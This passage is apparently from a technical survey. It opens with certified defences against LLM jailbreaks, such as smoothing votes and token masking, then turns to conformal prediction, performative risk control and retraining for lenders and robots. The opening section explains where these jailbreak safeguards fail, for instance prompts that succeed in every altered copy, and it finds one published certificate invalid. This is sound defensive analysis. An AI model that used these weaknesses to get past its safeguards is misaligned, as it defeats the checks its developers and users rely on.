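which falls below 5% at k = 6. With ε = 0.05, the probability for a single copy in the example is at least 92.9%, and ten copies still succeed more than 99.9% of the time.

These numbers depend on which attacks people use and how the defence alters the text. Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that a second type of attack would require a larger k, and that the curve may not carry over to other models. In their fit for a version of the defence that replaces a block of neighbouring characters, the success rate never falls below 4.3% and would reach 5% only at k = 28, more than the 24 characters that the defence changes in the example.

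The certificate also needs the condition to hold for the particular prompt a user submits, but the curve averages over 500 prompts. An average success rate of 4.4% could mean that every prompt works in 4.4% of its altered copies, in which case a vote stops nearly all of them. It could also mean that 22 of the 500 work in every copy and the rest in none, in which case no number of copies stops those 22. Users who share what works would soon make those prompts a large part of the traffic.

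A 2026 method with "guaranteed" in its title has a similar condition. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, alter each copy and then rewrite it as normal text before running the model. They prove that the vote refuses with probability at least 1 − ε if the model refuses a single copy with probability at least

1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N)).

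At ε = 0.05, this threshold is 89% for ten copies and 62% for 100, and it never falls below one half, however many copies are used. The refusal rate for a single copy depends on the attack. If an attack lowers that rate to 40%, a vote over 100 copies is a weaker defence than a single copy, since it refuses less than 3% of the time.

### Hiding part of the prompt

A certificate that holds for all attacks of a limited size would avoid this dependence. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes one called certified semantic smoothing. The defence makes copies of the prompt, hides a random selection of the user's tokens (words or parts of words) in each, and takes a vote across the copies on whether the prompt is safe. If a copy hides all the changed tokens, it gives the same result as before the change. The probability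 ρ that a copy hides them all is roughly (1 − m/n)ʲ when n is large, where n is the number of tokens in the user's text, m is the number left visible in each copy, and j is the number that someone has replaced.

Every vote could switch sides in the other copies, which make up a share 1 − ρ of the total. The winner is therefore safe only if its lead exceeds 2(1 − ρ), as Cheng and colleagues also conclude in their proof. However, their theorem states the weaker condition that the lead exceeds 1 − 2ρ, which does not follow. They recommend keeping 70% of the tokens, which makes ρ equal to 0.3 after a single replacement. The required lead is then 140% of the vote, which is impossible. For example, if the model switches its vote whenever the replaced token is visible, 70% of the votes switch, and the prediction changes even if the original vote was unanimous.

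The radii that Cheng and colleagues report, such as an average of 14.6 tokens at this setting, are therefore not valid certificates. Their test results do not depend on these certificates. On Llama 3, the defence cut the success rate of one type of attack from 84.2% to 1.2%, but this is weak evidence of how it would perform against attacks not yet devised.

The correct condition can certify some robustness if the defence hides most of the prompt. When the defence keeps 30% of the tokens, a large enough lead protects against one replaced token, and when it keeps 10%, against up to six. But the model answered only 34% of the questions on a general knowledge test correctly when the defence kept 10% of the tokens, compared with 68% when it kept 90%. The certificate also covers only replacements that leave every other token in place, and rewording a request can change nearly all of its tokens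 at once.

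## Guarding against every response in a stated set

Before release, the lender cannot observe how applicants will react to its model, but it may be able to list the reactions it considers possible. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* shows how to compute a threshold that works for every reaction on such a list.

### Calibrating on worst-case scores

A response is a rule Δ that turns a person's original features x into the features Δ(x) they submit. Borrowing from a cousin for a week is one response, and changing nothing is another. For each calibration record, the lender computes the score s(Δ(x), y) under every response on the list and keeps the largest. It then sets the threshold q at the k-th smallest of these worst-case scores, with k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ as before. A new applicant's prediction set contains every outcome whose score, computed from the submitted features, is at most q.

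The proof adds one step to the rank argument.

1. The new applicant also has a worst-case score, which depends on their original features and true outcome. The lender never sees it, but the proof only needs it to exist.
2. The worst-case score is the same function of every record. If the original records are exchangeable, the n + 1 worst-case scores are too, so the new one is at most q with probability at least 1 − α.
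3. Whenever this happens, the applicant's score is at most q under every response on the list, including the one they chose. The set therefore contains the true outcome.

The method now requires exchangeability only for people as they were before they responded. It still does not cover a change in who applies.

For a single calibration sample of independent records, coverage is at least

1 − α − √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

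with probability at least 1 − δ. With 999 records, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the extra term is 3.9 percentage points, which leaves 86.1%. The Beta distribution used earlier for ordinary intervals gives a better limit of about 88.4%, because the worst-case scores of independent records are also independent.

The lender can also calibrate a separate threshold for each group of applicants, but the proof for this version works only if people cannot change groups. A salaried applicant who claims to be self-employed would get the self-employed threshold, which may be too low for a salaried applicant.

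### The cost in width

Suppose the lender expects applicants to shift its prediction by at most 1 but does not assume a direction, because some people may want to look poorer than they are. The worst-case score is the absolute error plus 1, so the threshold rises from 1.645 to 2.645 and every interval becomes 61% wider. Coverage is about 99% if nobody shifts their prediction and 95% if everybody raises it by 1. Both figures exceed 90% because the guarantee requires the interval to contain the outcome under every listed shift at once, while a real applicant makes only one.

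A lender that is sure applicants will only raise the prediction can use a shorter list and a threshold of 2.34. It can do even better by first lowering every prediction by 0.5, so that the possible errors lie evenly on both sides.

| Shifts on the list | Threshold | Coverage if nobody moves | If everyone moves up by 1 | If everyone moves up by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.645 | 90% | 74% | 36% |
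| −1 to 1 | 2.645 | 99% | 95% | 74% |
| 0 to 1 | 2.34 | 98% | 91% | 63% |
| 0 to 1, predictions lowered by 0.5 | 2.145 | 95% | 95% | 74% |

When applicants respond in ways not on the list, coverage falls well below the target, though it stays higher than it does without protection (last column).

Some of the burden of this protection falls on honest applicants. Suppose the lender uses only a lower limit on capacity and approves anyone whose limit is at least 10. Guarding against upward shifts of 1 raises the one-sided threshold from 1.282 to 2.282. For an honest applicant with a prediction of 12, the lower limit drops from 10.7 to 9.7. The lender now rejects this applicant because of what others might do, which gives honest people a reason to start gaming the model.

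Mahrous and Di Pietro also object that worst-case sets may be unnecessarily wide when the real response is milder. They consider these sets suitable when the response is unknown and robustness matters most.

### Building the list

In the lender example, the list is a range of numbers. With many features, the lender needs a way to generate plausible responses, and *Strategic Conformal Prediction* offers three.

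The first way to list the responses uses benefits and costs, as in strategic classification. The lender computes each person's best response, then repeats the calculation with higher costs, so the list runs from a full best response to no change. The benefit can come from the prediction set itself. For example, a student who wants a university's model to rule out "will drop out" would choose features that give this outcome the highest possible score.

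The lender can also write a simulator that takes a person's features and returns slightly altered ones. Applying it repeatedly gives a list of responses that take more and more effort. The paper suggests that language models could simulate people from particular groups, after calibration against real behavior.

Random search is a simple kind of simulator. At each step, a simulated person tries a few small random changes and keeps the most beneficial one. The method needs a benefit function but avoids solving a difficult optimization problem for every calibration record.

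### Experiments with simulated responses

*Strategic Conformal Prediction* reports tests on nine public datasets. The researchers simulated people's responses using either benefits and costs or random search. The predictions came from XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The researchers trained one version of each model normally and retrained a second version ten times, each time on the features that people would submit in response to the previous version.

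The target was 90% coverage under all listed responses at once. Across the 36 combinations of dataset, model and type of response, ordinary conformal prediction achieved 6% to 78% coverage, and the worst-case method achieved 87% to 92%. The table covers four of the datasets, with responses based on benefits and costs. Each cell shows the normal model first and the retrained model second.

| Dataset | Ordinary coverage | Worst-case coverage | Labels added per set |
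|---|---|---|---|
| Student dropout | 57%, 76% | 90%, 91% | 1.08, 0.52 |
| Spam | 15%, 40% | 91%, 90% | 1.06, 0.38 |
| Credit default in Taiwan | 77%, 75% | 90%, 90% | 0.46, 0.39 |
| Census income | 37%, 60% | 89%, 90% | 1.65, 0.99 |

The census model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, so a set can contain at most two labels. Since the average increase was 1.65 labels, most of the enlarged sets contained both labels under at least one response and so ruled out nothing. Retraining reduced the increase to about one label, for the same reason that lowering the lender's predictions narrowed its intervals. If people can easily fool the model, calibration can restore coverage only by making the sets large.

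The simulated people in these tests used the responses on the list, so the results confirm the theorem but do not show whether a list would match real people. On the dropout data, the researchers also let the simulated students take more or fewer random-search steps than the list allowed for. Coverage held when the students took fewer steps but usually fell below the target when they took more, unless the list already had so many steps that extra ones changed little. When the researchers added noise to the responses without including it in the list, the retrained model, which had the smaller sets, was less robust to it.

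### Changed outcomes and moving thresholds

The proof keeps the true outcome y fixed. If applicants' capacity rises as much as the prediction, the extra width is unnecessary. The problem is worse if the model harms outcomes, as when a high interest rate causes a default. The lender could list joint changes to x and y, and the same rank argument would apply, but *Strategic Conformal Prediction* leaves this extension to future work. Such a list can easily become too broad. For example, if it includes a switch between repaying and defaulting for every applicant, at least 90% of applicants get a set that contains both outcomes.

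The method also assumes that the listed responses do not depend on the final threshold. Real applicants may move just far enough to be approved, and that distance depends on q, which the lender computes from the list. The lender can avoid this circularity by listing the responses to every possible threshold. In the earlier example, where approval was worth at most 2 points of effort, a list of all upward shifts from 0 to 2 covers every move worth making, whatever the value of q. This makes the list longer and the intervals wider.

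### Responses that are almost on the list

Suppose people's real response is Δ\*, which is not on the list. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* proves that coverage is at least

1 − α − the minimum over listed Δ of E[TV(Δ(x), Δ\*(x))],

where E is the average over people. The total variation distance compares the features that the same person might submit under the two responses. The proof is the same as for the earlier bound on coverage after release.

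If responses are deterministic, each person submits one definite set of features, and the distance is 0 if the two responses agree exactly and 1 otherwise. Suppose the only listed response raises the prediction by 1, but people raise it by 1.001. The distance is 1 for everybody, so the bound falls below zero, even though real coverage hardly changes.

The bound is more useful when responses are random. If the listed shift is normally distributed around 1 with standard deviation 0.5, and the real shift is distributed the same way around 1.1, the distance is about 0.08 and the guarantee falls from 90% to 82%. The paper therefore recommends lists with some randomness. But adding noise to the list doesn't help if people respond deterministically, because the distance between a smooth distribution and a single point is still 1.

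If the mistake is small and deterministic, so that the real response never raises a score more than 0.001 above its worst listed value, the lender can add 0.001 to the threshold and keep the full guarantee.

### Limiting the change in the score

*Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of correction without a list of responses. The analyst specifies only the largest distance t by which someone might change an input. If a change of up to t can raise a score by at most M, the analyst adds M to the ordinary threshold q. Any score that was at most q before the change is at most q + M after it, so coverage stays at least 1 − α.

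For a neural network, M is usually unknown, so Gendler and colleagues replace the score with a smoothed one. They add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, average a score between 0 and 1 over those copies, and apply Φ⁻¹ to the average. By the reasoning behind the certified radius, a change of length t in the input raises this smoothed score by at most t/σ. With σ = 0.5 and t = 0.25, a threshold of 0.90 on the average score rises to about 0.96. On CIFAR-10 images, an attack reduced the ordinary method's coverage from 90% to about 30%, while the smoothed method reached its target with slightly larger sets.

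The theorem assumes an exact average over the noise, but the analyst can use only finitely many noisy copies. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) reports that a later version, which corrects for this sampling error, often produces sets that contain every label. The paper instead uses software for verifying neural networks to bound the output for all inputs within the allowed distance. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs only one noisy copy per input, but its guarantee requires random noise that the attacker cannot anticipate. If the noise is fixed, an attacker can break coverage. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) applies a similar correction each time a robot's control policy changes.

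A distance limit is easier to state than a list, but it also protects against changes that nobody would want to make. For the lender, it raises the threshold from 2.34 to 2.645. *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023) is less conservative because it protects against most changes from a specified distribution instead of all of them. This is reasonable for random noise, but applicants look for the change that benefits them most, which may be one that the guarantee doesn't cover.

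### Limiting the change in the distribution

Distributionally robust methods do not require a description of what any individual might do. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) have the analyst limit how far the distribution of scores can move, measured by an f-divergence. An f-divergence is the average, over the old distribution, of a convex function f of the ratio of the new probability density to the old. They prove that the worst-case threshold is a higher quantile of the old scores, and that the quantile's level depends only on α, f and the allowed distance.

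A common choice of f is (ratio − 1)², which gives the chi-squared divergence. When everyone moves by 1 in the lender example, the distribution of absolute errors shifts by about 0.54 on this scale. To guard against every distribution within that distance, the lender must use the 98.6% quantile instead of the 90% quantile, which gives a threshold of 2.46. But the lender has no obvious way to know the distance before release. Cauchois and colleagues propose estimating it from plausible shifts in existing data, and describe their approach as well motivated but heuristic.

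Total variation is easier to interpret but gives less protection. It adds the allowed distance to the quantile level, 1 − α. For a shift of 0.5, the distance between the score distributions is about 0.06 and the threshold is 2.03. For a shift of 1, the distance is about 0.21, so the required level exceeds 100% and no finite threshold is enough.

*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) describes the allowed responses with two numbers that a lender could discuss with its fraud department. Everyone may raise their score by up to M, and a share h of people may change theirs in any way. The threshold is M plus the quantile of the old scores at level 1 − α + h, where α is the allowed error rate. Unlike methods based on f-divergences, this one allows scores to cluster at values that were impossible before release. It gives no useful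 limit once h reaches α, because the unrestricted people alone could then account for all the allowed errors.

| What the lender specifies | Threshold at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Applicants raise the prediction by 0 to 1 | 2.34 |
| No score rises by more than 1 | 2.645 |
| Chi-squared divergence of scores is at most 0.54 | 2.46 |
| Total variation distance of scores is at most 0.21 | Infinite |
| 95% of scores rise by at most 1, the rest by any amount | 2.96 |

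The lender can also limit worst-case protection to the part of the shift that it cannot measure. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) uses importance weights to handle the change in the features and an f-divergence to bound only the change in outcomes given the features. When applicants game the model, the lender still has to guess how large the change in outcomes given the features will be.

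Aolaritei and colleagues tried their method on wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations, with 182 possible labels. The best settings reached 90% coverage with sets of about seven labels. They found those settings by comparing many combinations on labelled photographs from the new locations, but a lender has no such data on the day of release.

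## Loosening a threshold in small, tested steps

A lender that guards against every response on a list may be stricter than necessary, because applicants might never respond in some of those ways. If it can release its model gradually, it can instead start with a setting so cautious that no response could do harm, observe how applicants respond, and relax the setting a little at a time. In *Performative Risk Control*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a rule for how far each step may go and prove that it keeps the loss within a limit throughout the process.

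### The update rule

As in ordinary risk control, a larger threshold λ means more caution and a smaller loss. But people now respond to the threshold, so the expected loss R(λ′, λ) depends on both the threshold they have responded to, λ′, and the one the lender applies, λ. The lender wants R(λ, λ) to stay below α, but until it deploys λ, it can only collect data from people who have responded to some other threshold.

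The first threshold must have zero loss. For example, the lender could send every application to a human reviewer, so that the model approves nobody by itself. At each step, the lender collects n labelled cases under the current threshold λ′ and moves to the smallest λ that satisfies

measured loss + c + τ(λ′ − λ) ≤ α.

The measured loss is the average loss λ would have had on those n cases. The confidence width c covers sampling error in that average. The third term, the step-size margin, covers people's response to the step, which the data cannot yet show. The lender chooses τ as an upper limit on how much this response adds to the loss per unit of loosening.

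### Why every threshold on the way is safe

The loss at the new threshold has two parts:

R(λ, λ) = R(λ′, λ) + [R(λ, λ) − R(λ′, λ)].

The first part concerns people whom the lender has already sampled, so it is at most the measured loss plus c. The part in brackets is the effect of the new response. Li and colleagues assume that the distribution of losses moves by at most L in Wasserstein distance per unit change in the threshold. The average loss cannot change by more than this distance, so the part in brackets is at most L(λ′ − λ). If τ is at least L, the two parts total at most α.

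The lender picks λ after seeing the data, so it might choose a threshold whose measured loss is low by chance. But as in ordinary risk control, it loosens the threshold too far only if its bound fails at one fixed threshold, here the one where R(λ′, λ) + τ(λ′ − λ) equals α.

Each step has a minimum length, so there are at most N steps. The lender makes c wide enough that each step's bound fails with probability at most δ/N, so with probability at least 1 − δ, no bound fails and the loss stays at or below α at every threshold from the first to the last.

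The procedure ends with the first step no longer than (Δα − 2c)/(2τ), where Δα is a gap the lender chooses. Li and colleagues prove that the final loss is then at least α − Δα, so the lender is not needlessly strict. Δα must exceed 2c. If the sample is too small for that, the procedure never leaves the safe threshold.

The rule can still work when applicants crowd at a cutoff, although no finite L exists for them in total variation distance. Suppose applicants will add up to 2 points to their score, and the lender lowers its cutoff from 10 to 9.9. At the old cutoff, everyone who started at 8 or above already had a score of at least 10, so the measured loss at 9.9 includes them all. The response to the new cutoff adds only people who started between 7.9 and 8, a group that shrinks as the step gets smaller. Li and colleagues state their assumption for both tightening and loosening, so it strictly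 fails here, but their proof uses it only for loosening.

### A worked example

Suppose the loss on a population that does not respond is 0.3(1 − λ). The lender sets α = 0.2, c = 0.02 and τ = 0.5, and starts at λ = 1. The first step must satisfy

0.3(1 − λ) + 0.02 + 0.5(1 − λ) ≤ 0.2,

which gives λ = 0.775. The measured loss there is only 0.0675, while the step-size margin takes up 0.1125, more than half of the allowed loss.

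If applicants do not respond, the lender will see this in the next sample and can use the unused margin for another step. The thresholds run 0.775, 0.634, 0.546, 0.492 and onwards towards 0.4, where the loss is 0.18. Each step covers 37.5% of the remaining distance. A larger τ would make the steps shorter, but they would still approach 0.4. With Δα = 0.06, the minimum step length is 0.02, and the procedure ends after seven steps at 0.422.

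The table shows what happens if applicants do respond, ignoring sampling error. The first column is the extra loss that their response causes per unit of loosening.

| Extra loss from the response | Thresholds | Loss after the first step | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.775, 0.634, …, 0.422 | 7% | 17% |
| 0.25 | 0.775, 0.705, 0.683, 0.676 | 12% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.775 | 18% | 18% |
| 1 | 0.775 | 29% | 29% |

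The first step is the same in every row, because the data from λ = 1 contain no response to any looser threshold. In the last row, the response is twice as strong as τ allows for, and the loss rises to 29%, above the 20% target. The excess over α can be as large as (L − τ) times the length of the step. The first step is the longest, and the lender takes it when it knows least about the response. A lender that doubts its value of τ could therefore limit the first step to, say, 0.05, which would keep the loss at 6.5% even in the last row.

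The rule also can't tighten a threshold after loosening it. In the last row, the measured loss on the second sample is 29%, but the procedure still returns 0.775 as its final answer. It should include a step that goes back to the previous threshold when the measured loss exceeds α.

When the lender collects data matters as much as τ. The proof assumes that applicants have finished responding to each threshold before the lender collects data under it. Suppose τ = 0.5 is exactly right, but the lender takes each sample before any applicants have responded. It then sees the same data as in the first row and loosens the threshold to 0.422. Once applicants have responded, the loss is 46%.

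### Simulated credit applicants

Li and colleagues tested the method on a public credit dataset with about 150,000 borrowers, of whom about 10,000 became seriously delinquent. They simulated applicants who lowered their predicted risk by 0.3 whenever this was enough for automatic approval. The loss was the share of all applicants whom the model approved automatically and who later became delinquent. The limit was α = 0.3, with Δα = 0.082, δ = 0.1 and 2,000 cases per step.

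The researchers had written the response themselves, so they could calculate that L was at most 1.38. With τ = 1 and τ = 2, almost every run ended with a loss in the intended range, from 0.218 to 0.3. The share of runs outside this range didn't pass 10% until τ fell to somewhere between 0.5 and 0.2. A τ well below the calculated limit was therefore often enough, probably because that limit assumes the score distribution is as dense at every threshold as it is at its densest point. A lender that doesn't know the response cannot count on the same margin.

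The limit of 0.3 was also loose. Li and colleagues had sampled the data so that about 43% of applicants were delinquent, and approving everybody would have given a loss of 0.43. The model could therefore approve about 70% of the delinquent applicants and still stay within the limit.

A second experiment kept the real delinquency rate of 6.4% and gave each delinquency a random cost between 0 and 1. It limited the average cost among the worst 10% of cases to 0.25, compared with 0.32 if everybody were approved. Averaging over only a tenth of the cases can magnify the effect of a response tenfold, so τ had to be at least 2.05 although L was at most 0.205. Every run ended in the intended range, but each step needed 10,000 cases and Δα had to be 0.12, nearly half the limit.

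### Robots among people who react

A self-driving car has the same circular problem. It predicts a pedestrian's path and stays at least a certain distance, the safety radius, away from it. Conformal prediction can set the radius by taking the largest prediction error from each recorded trip and using the 90% quantile of those errors. But the radius determines how the car drives, and pedestrians react to that. With a smaller radius, the car passes closer, people step aside, and the prediction errors may exceed the radius.

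*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* handles this much as Li and colleagues handle loosening. The car starts with a radius known to be safe. After each batch of trips, the new radius is the measured quantile q plus β times the change in the car's controls, where β limits how far pedestrians' paths can shift per unit of that change. The new controls depend on the new radius, so the radius appears on both sides of the equation. If the added margin is at most κ times the change in radius, and q is below the current radius r, the solution is

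new radius = (q + κr) / (1 + κ).

In a test with simulated quadcopters, r was 8 metres, q was 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6, so the new radius was 3.82 metres. After five updates, the radius was about 1 metre. Unlike the rule of Li and colleagues, this one can also reverse direction, because a second formula enlarges the radius when q exceeds r.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, start from the opposite end, with no margin for prediction errors. They record trips, compute a conformal margin, move the current margin most of the way towards it, and repeat until the margin stops changing, at which point it is valid for the behavior it causes.

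*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) again begins from a safe start, this time for teams of cooperating robots that compute their margins by exchanging messages with their neighbours. Robots on the same mission influence one another, so their errors are not independent. The method therefore counts each mission as one data point per class of robot, however many robots take part.

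| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* | Safety with probability 1 − α after each update | Safe first radius, known limit on the response | Pedestrian test: radius shrank to 0.78 with coverage kept at the 90% target |
| Binny and Dixit | Safety once the margin has settled | A change in the margin causes a smaller change in the next one | Three robots: 97% of runs succeeded, against 88.5% with a single calibration |
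| Cherenson and Panagou | Coverage for each class of robot after each update | Safe first margin, known limit on the response, independent missions | Shared payload: coverage of 96% and 99.9% for a target of 90% |

The pedestrian test gives the clearest evidence that the extra margin matters. When the researchers recalibrated without it, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds. The first policy probably kept the car so far from the pedestrian that it hardly affected them, which made the measured errors misleadingly small. In the quadcopter test, no method caused a collision, because the researchers had trained the other aircraft to avoid collisions.

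The planner's guarantee covers one update at a time. Each update in these tests could fail with probability 5%, so the chance that at least one of 20 updates fails could be as high as 100%. To be 95% sure that all 20 are safe, the operator would have to limit each update's chance of failure to 0.25%. Li and colleagues make the same correction by dividing δ by the number of steps.

Binny and Dixit report that success rates improved by up to 9.6%. This is the relative increase from 88.5% to 97%, or 8.5 percentage points, in a version that also retrains the predictor every round. Without retraining, 87.5% of runs succeeded, slightly fewer than with a single calibration, and the margins began to change again after they had seemed to settle. Repeated calibration did make the margins more accurate. The target was for the robots' true positions to fall outside the margin 10% of the time, and they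 did so 40% of the time after a single calibration and 11% of the time after four rounds.

The guarantee does not cover the rounds before the margin settles, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a street. In the retrained version with three robots, positions fell outside the margin 71% of the time in the first round, and the target was not met until the fourth.

Both methods with a safe start need a limit on the response, but they get it from different sources. Cherenson and Panagou could derive one for drones that carry a payload together because they knew every drone's control software and had limits on the disturbances. Even so, the margin for the heavy-lift drones shrank only from 1.5 to 1.48 newtons, while the margin for the light-lift drones fell to 0.16. In a second test, ground vehicles and drones had to keep formation while avoiding obstacles. The method kept coverage above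 90%. When the limit was set to zero for comparison, coverage fell below that level and more robots hit obstacles after the first update.

No one has equations that describe how a pedestrian behaves. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* gives a general formula for β, but the result can grow exponentially with the length of the trip. If each time step can amplify a disturbance by 10%, 50 steps can amplify it more than a hundredfold. The paper suggests estimating β from data instead, which adds the chance of a wrong estimate to the chance that the guarantee fails.

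### What a lender would need

A safe starting point is easy to choose, but developers may learn little from it. A chatbot filter that blocks every message lets no attack through, but people would stop using the chatbot, and the developer would have nobody to learn from. The lender avoids this problem because human reviewers can still approve applicants while the model approves nobody.

The reviewers also make it harder to measure the loss of a looser threshold, because the lender must know whether applicants whom the model does not yet approve would repay. The dataset that Li and colleagues used records the outcome for every borrower, but a real lender learns it only for applicants whom its reviewers approve. These applicants are likely to be safer than the rest, so the measured loss would be too low. The lender could fill the gap by approving some applicants at random, but more borrowers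 would default. A hospital that predicts a set of diagnoses has less difficulty measuring the loss, since it may learn the true diagnosis whatever the set contained.

Each step also needs a new sample. In the worked example, with δ = 0.05 and at most 50 steps, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 9,500 cases per step for a width of 0.02, or 66,500 for all seven steps. If the lender doubles τ to 1 to be cautious, it needs 12 steps and about 124,000 cases. Cherenson and Panagou leave reusing data from earlier margins to future work.

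For loans, the waiting time is probably a bigger obstacle than the number of cases. If it takes two years to see who defaults, seven steps take 14 years. The proof assumes that the same threshold always produces the same population, and a recession during those years would violate this assumption even if τ were right. The method suits systems whose errors show up within days, such as a message filter whose decisions people check by hand.

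The lender can at least test its choice of τ after each step by comparing the loss it measured in advance for the new threshold with the actual loss. In the last row of the table, these are 6.75% and 29.25%. Dividing the difference, 0.225, by the step size, also 0.225, gives a response of 1, so τ = 0.5 was too low. But the guarantee depends on the response to the next step, and this test only measures the response to a step already taken.

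## Calibrating where repeated retraining settles

The procedure of Li and colleagues changes one threshold and leaves the model unchanged. When a model's predictions get worse, however, developers often retrain the whole model. People then respond to the new model, so the next data differ again. If this process settles, the developer can calibrate the model on the resulting population, and further retraining will not make the calibration data obsolete.

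### Stable and optimal models

A model is performatively stable if it is optimal for the distribution that its deployment produces. A lender can check this by retraining on data collected after release. If the model is stable, retraining returns the same model.

A performatively optimal model has the lowest risk of all models when each model's risk is measured on the population it would produce. The lender can't check optimality in the same way, because data from one release contain no responses to other models.

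Perdomo and colleagues (2020) give a coin-flip example in which the two differ. In lending terms, suppose half of applicants are in a stronger group and half in a weaker one. The lender predicts that a share 0.5 + θ of the stronger group and 0.5 − θ of the weaker group will repay. With θ = 0, 60% of the stronger group and 40% of the weaker group repay. Each increase of 0.1 in θ raises repayment by 3 percentage points in the stronger group and lowers it by 3 points in the weaker group, perhaps because a better prediction brings a lower interest rate.

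Retraining sets the prediction equal to the observed repayment rate, so the stable model satisfies θ = 0.1 + 0.3θ, which gives θ ≈ 0.143. At this point, the lender correctly predicts that 64.3% of the stronger group will repay. However, the mean squared error is lowest at θ = 0.25, where the lender predicts 75% and only 67.5% repay. Despite this gap, the error falls from 0.230 to 0.225 because the model makes both groups' outcomes easier to predict. Repayment in the weaker group falls from 35.7% to 32.5%.

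Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first way of reducing error "learning" and the second "steering". *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar pattern for a single yes-or-no outcome. When outcomes follow predictions, a model fitted to existing data is unbiased and leaves the average outcome unchanged, while the optimal model makes exaggerated predictions. When outcomes move against predictions, as with traffic forecasts, the model fitted to existing data has the larger bias. Depending on how people respond, a lender might reasonably prefer a stable model to an optimal one.

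### When retraining converges

The simplest model that Mahrous and Di Pietro study predicts a single number θ for everyone. Once people have responded, the outcome Y follows a normal distribution with mean 0.3 + Lθ and variance 1. Under squared error, retraining sets θ to the mean outcome, so

new θ = 0.3 + L · (old θ).

The stable point θ\* satisfies θ\* = 0.3 + Lθ\*, so θ\* = 0.3/(1 − L). Subtracting this equation from the update shows that each round multiplies the distance to θ\* by L.

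| L | First retrained models, starting from 0 | Stable point | Rounds to come within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3, 0.45, 0.525, 0.563 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 0.3, 0.51, 0.657, 0.760 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 0.3, 0.57, 0.813, 1.032 | 3 | 33 |

At L = 1, retraining adds 0.3 in every round and never settles. At L = 1.2, the stable point is −1.5, but retraining moves away from it, through 0.3, 0.66 and 1.09. The stable point in this example is also optimal, because only the mean of the outcome responds. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) reports that the stable and optimal points differ when the model also changes the covariance of the data.

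Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence for a much larger class of models under three assumptions. First, the loss is strongly convex, so its slope grows by at least γ per unit of distance from the minimum. Second, changing a data point by one unit changes this slope by at most β. Third, changing the model by one unit shifts the data distribution by at most L in Wasserstein distance. If ρ = Lβ/γ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ.

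The proof compares what retraining does after two different models, θ and φ. Let G(θ) and G(φ) be the retrained models.

1. On the data that φ produces, the average slope of the loss at G(φ) is zero, because G(φ) is the minimum there.
2. The data that θ produces are at most L times the distance between θ and φ away. On those data, the slope at G(φ) is therefore at most βL times that distance.
3. The minimum for those data is G(θ), so the slope at G(φ) is also at least γ times the distance between G(φ) and G(θ).

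The distance between the retrained models is therefore at most ρ times the distance between the old ones. Retraining leaves the stable model unchanged, so setting φ to the stable model gives the result. For squared error in the simple model, β and γ are both 2, so ρ = L. Kehrenberg and colleagues stress that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the three assumptions fails.

### Coverage at the stable point

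Mahrous and Di Pietro combine retraining with split conformal prediction. Their transfer theorem covers a lender that stops retraining at a model f within distance ε of a stable model f\*. The lender collects new records from people who have responded to f and computes its threshold from them. Under the stable distribution D(f\*), the resulting prediction sets have coverage of at least

1 − α − Lε,

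where L is now the sensitivity in total variation distance. The proof has two steps.

1. The new records come from D(f), so by the rank argument the sets have coverage of at least 1 − α for applicants from D(f).
2. D(f) and D(f\*) are at most Lε apart, and coverage can't fall by more than the total variation distance.

With L = 0.5 and ε = 0.02, the lender loses at most one percentage point.

The first step works without a stable model or a limit on L. A lender that keeps using f faces D(f), so it already has its full 90% coverage, provided that people respond to the model and not to the width of its intervals. However, the model fits its population imperfectly. In the simple model with L = 0.9, a lender that stops after one round predicts 0.3 while the mean outcome is 0.57. Recalibration raises its margin from 1.645 to about 1.70, which makes the intervals only 4% wider. The stable point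 matters more to a lender that wants to keep retraining, because every new model changes the population and needs new calibration data.

### The limit at L = 1

Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that if the sensitivity L is 1 or more, a procedure can guarantee coverage at the stable point in every environment with that sensitivity only if it sometimes returns the set of all possible outcomes. The proof uses two environments that a lender can't tell apart. In both, the lender predicts the same repayment probability θ for everyone. The actual repayment rate in the first is θ + b, up to a maximum of 1 − b, where b is a small number. In the second, it is θ − b, down to a minimum of b. Retraining moves the prediction up to 1 − b in the first and down to b in the second.

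Suppose b is 0.0005 and the lender can observe 1,000 loans. If it predicts a 50% chance of repayment, the expected number of repayments is 500.5 in the first environment and 499.5 in the second, but chance typically moves the count by about 16. Predicting 0.1% hardly helps, since the expected counts are then 1.5 and 0.5. At the stable points, however, 99.95% of applicants repay in the first environment and 0.05% in the second, so a prediction set that contains only "repays" is almost always right in the first and almost always wrong in the second. With enough data the lender could detect a b of this size, but for every sample size there is a smaller b that it would miss.

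The theorem rules out a procedure that works in every environment, but some environments with a strong response are easy. Suppose the repayment rate is 0.5 + 2θ, capped at 0.95. The sensitivity is 2, but retraining still reaches the stable point of 0.95 within two rounds from any starting prediction. The set that contains only "repays" then has 95% coverage.

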